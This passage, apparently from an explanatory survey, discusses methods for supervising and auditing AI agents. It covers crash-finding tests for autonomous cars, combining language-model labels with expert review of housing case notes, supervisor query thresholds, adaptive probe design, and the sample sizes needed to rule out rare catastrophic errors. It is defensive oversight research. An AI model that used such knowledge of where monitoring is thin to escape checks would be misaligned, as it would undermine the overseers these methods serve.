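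Their explanation fits the earlier distinction between criticality and risk. The gap is large for a car that follows at a safe distance with other cars on both sides, and small for one that will crash whatever it does. The researchers also trained a classifier on people's judgements of danger, and it did better. In one traffic setting, the median share of unsafe responses in the crashes it found was 32%, compared with 21% for the distance-based reward. But some of that extra danger may have come after the last chance to avoid the crash, so the result doesn't show that the classifier is better at locating mistakes.

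### Where should experts spend their time?

Experts can also judge recorded decisions, and the best cases to show them again depend on the goal. In *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records*, Chae, Nwankwo and colleagues (2026) worked with a nonprofit that helps homeless people apply for housing. The researchers wanted to estimate what would happen if staff contacted clients more often. The outcomes were recorded in about 40,000 case notes, too many for experts to read.

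A language model could label the notes cheaply, but it missed a lot of progress. Experts found that 4.6% of a sample recorded a major milestone, while the model's figure was 3.6 percentage points lower. The researchers therefore combined the model's labels with a limited number from experts. The basic correction is

*corrected value = model's label + (expert's label − model's label) / (probability of asking the expert)*

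where the second term is zero if no expert reads the note. Suppose the model gives a client's progress a value of 0.2, the true value is 1, and the probability of asking an expert is 25%. With the expert's label, the corrected value is 0.2 + 0.8/0.25 = 3.4. Without it, the value stays at 0.2. The average is 0.25 × 3.4 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 1, which is correct despite the model's error.

The average is right for any probability above zero, so the researchers can choose the probabilities that make the final estimate most precise. They first label a small batch to learn where expert labels would help most, then distribute the rest accordingly. For housing placements, this method needed 26% to 31% fewer expert labels than random selection to reach the same precision.

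The method suits an organisation that wants to know how well a policy works overall. It does not prioritise critical decisions whose outcomes the model already labels reliably. It also reviews decisions only after they are made, so it cannot prevent the mistakes in them. Someone looking for the worst individual mistakes would have to send experts different records.

### What if nobody knows the error rates?

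The strongest practical objection to combining baselines in this way is that it requires error rates, which nobody has for a new agent. The 0.1% and 5% in the example were assumptions, and if they are wrong, so are the expected losses. Precise-looking numbers may then give a supervisor false confidence. A random-action baseline at least requires no guess about how the agent will fail.

One reply is that many decisions don't need an exact error rate. If a supervisor is right 90% of the time and each call has a cost of 1, asking in state B is worthwhile when the agent errs on more than 1/(0.9 × 30), or 3.7%, of visits. In state A the threshold is 11%. The supervisor needs to know only whether the true rate is above the threshold. For B, about 80 independent visits without an error would establish with 95% confidence that it is below.

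Testers can also start with a rough surrogate model and correct it. In the method of Feng and colleagues, the surrogate only chooses the tests, and the new car's results determine the estimate. NRC guidance describes a similar approach to human error in nuclear plants, where analysts estimate the probability of rare mistakes from data, models or expert judgement. Choosing a uniform distribution is also a guess about how an agent will fail, and usually a less informed one than an expert's, although experts can be badly wrong.

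A few well-chosen trials can then fill the largest gaps. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, combine records from an older system with a limited number of new trials. They measure how poorly the data cover the new agent's behaviour with

*mismatch = Σ (share of the new agent's time)² / (share of the data)*

where the sum is over all combinations of state and action. The lowest possible value is 1. Suppose the new agent would divide its time equally between two such combinations, but 90% of the old records come from one of them. The mismatch is 0.25/0.9 + 0.25/0.1, or about 2.8. Adding an equal number of trials, with 90% of them in the neglected combination, reduces it to 1.

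Their upper limit on the squared error is proportional to the mismatch divided by the number of runs. Doubling the data with more of the same records would halve this limit, while the targeted trials would divide it by about 5.6. In a grid world, a lunar-landing game and driving scenarios from real traffic records, the method gave more accurate estimates than the alternatives they tried. The trials must take place somewhere safe, such as a simulator, because the agent may fail in them.

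These replies work less well for rare errors with very large losses. To show with 95% confidence that an agent errs on fewer than 0.1% of its visits to a state, a tester needs about 3,000 independent visits without an error. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million. An update to the agent can invalidate the old results, and one agent's error rate doesn't show how often many copies will fail together.

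When testers can't establish a rate that low, they can still use the potential loss, which doesn't depend on the rate. In state B, for example, they could block the one disastrous action and let the agent choose among the other three.
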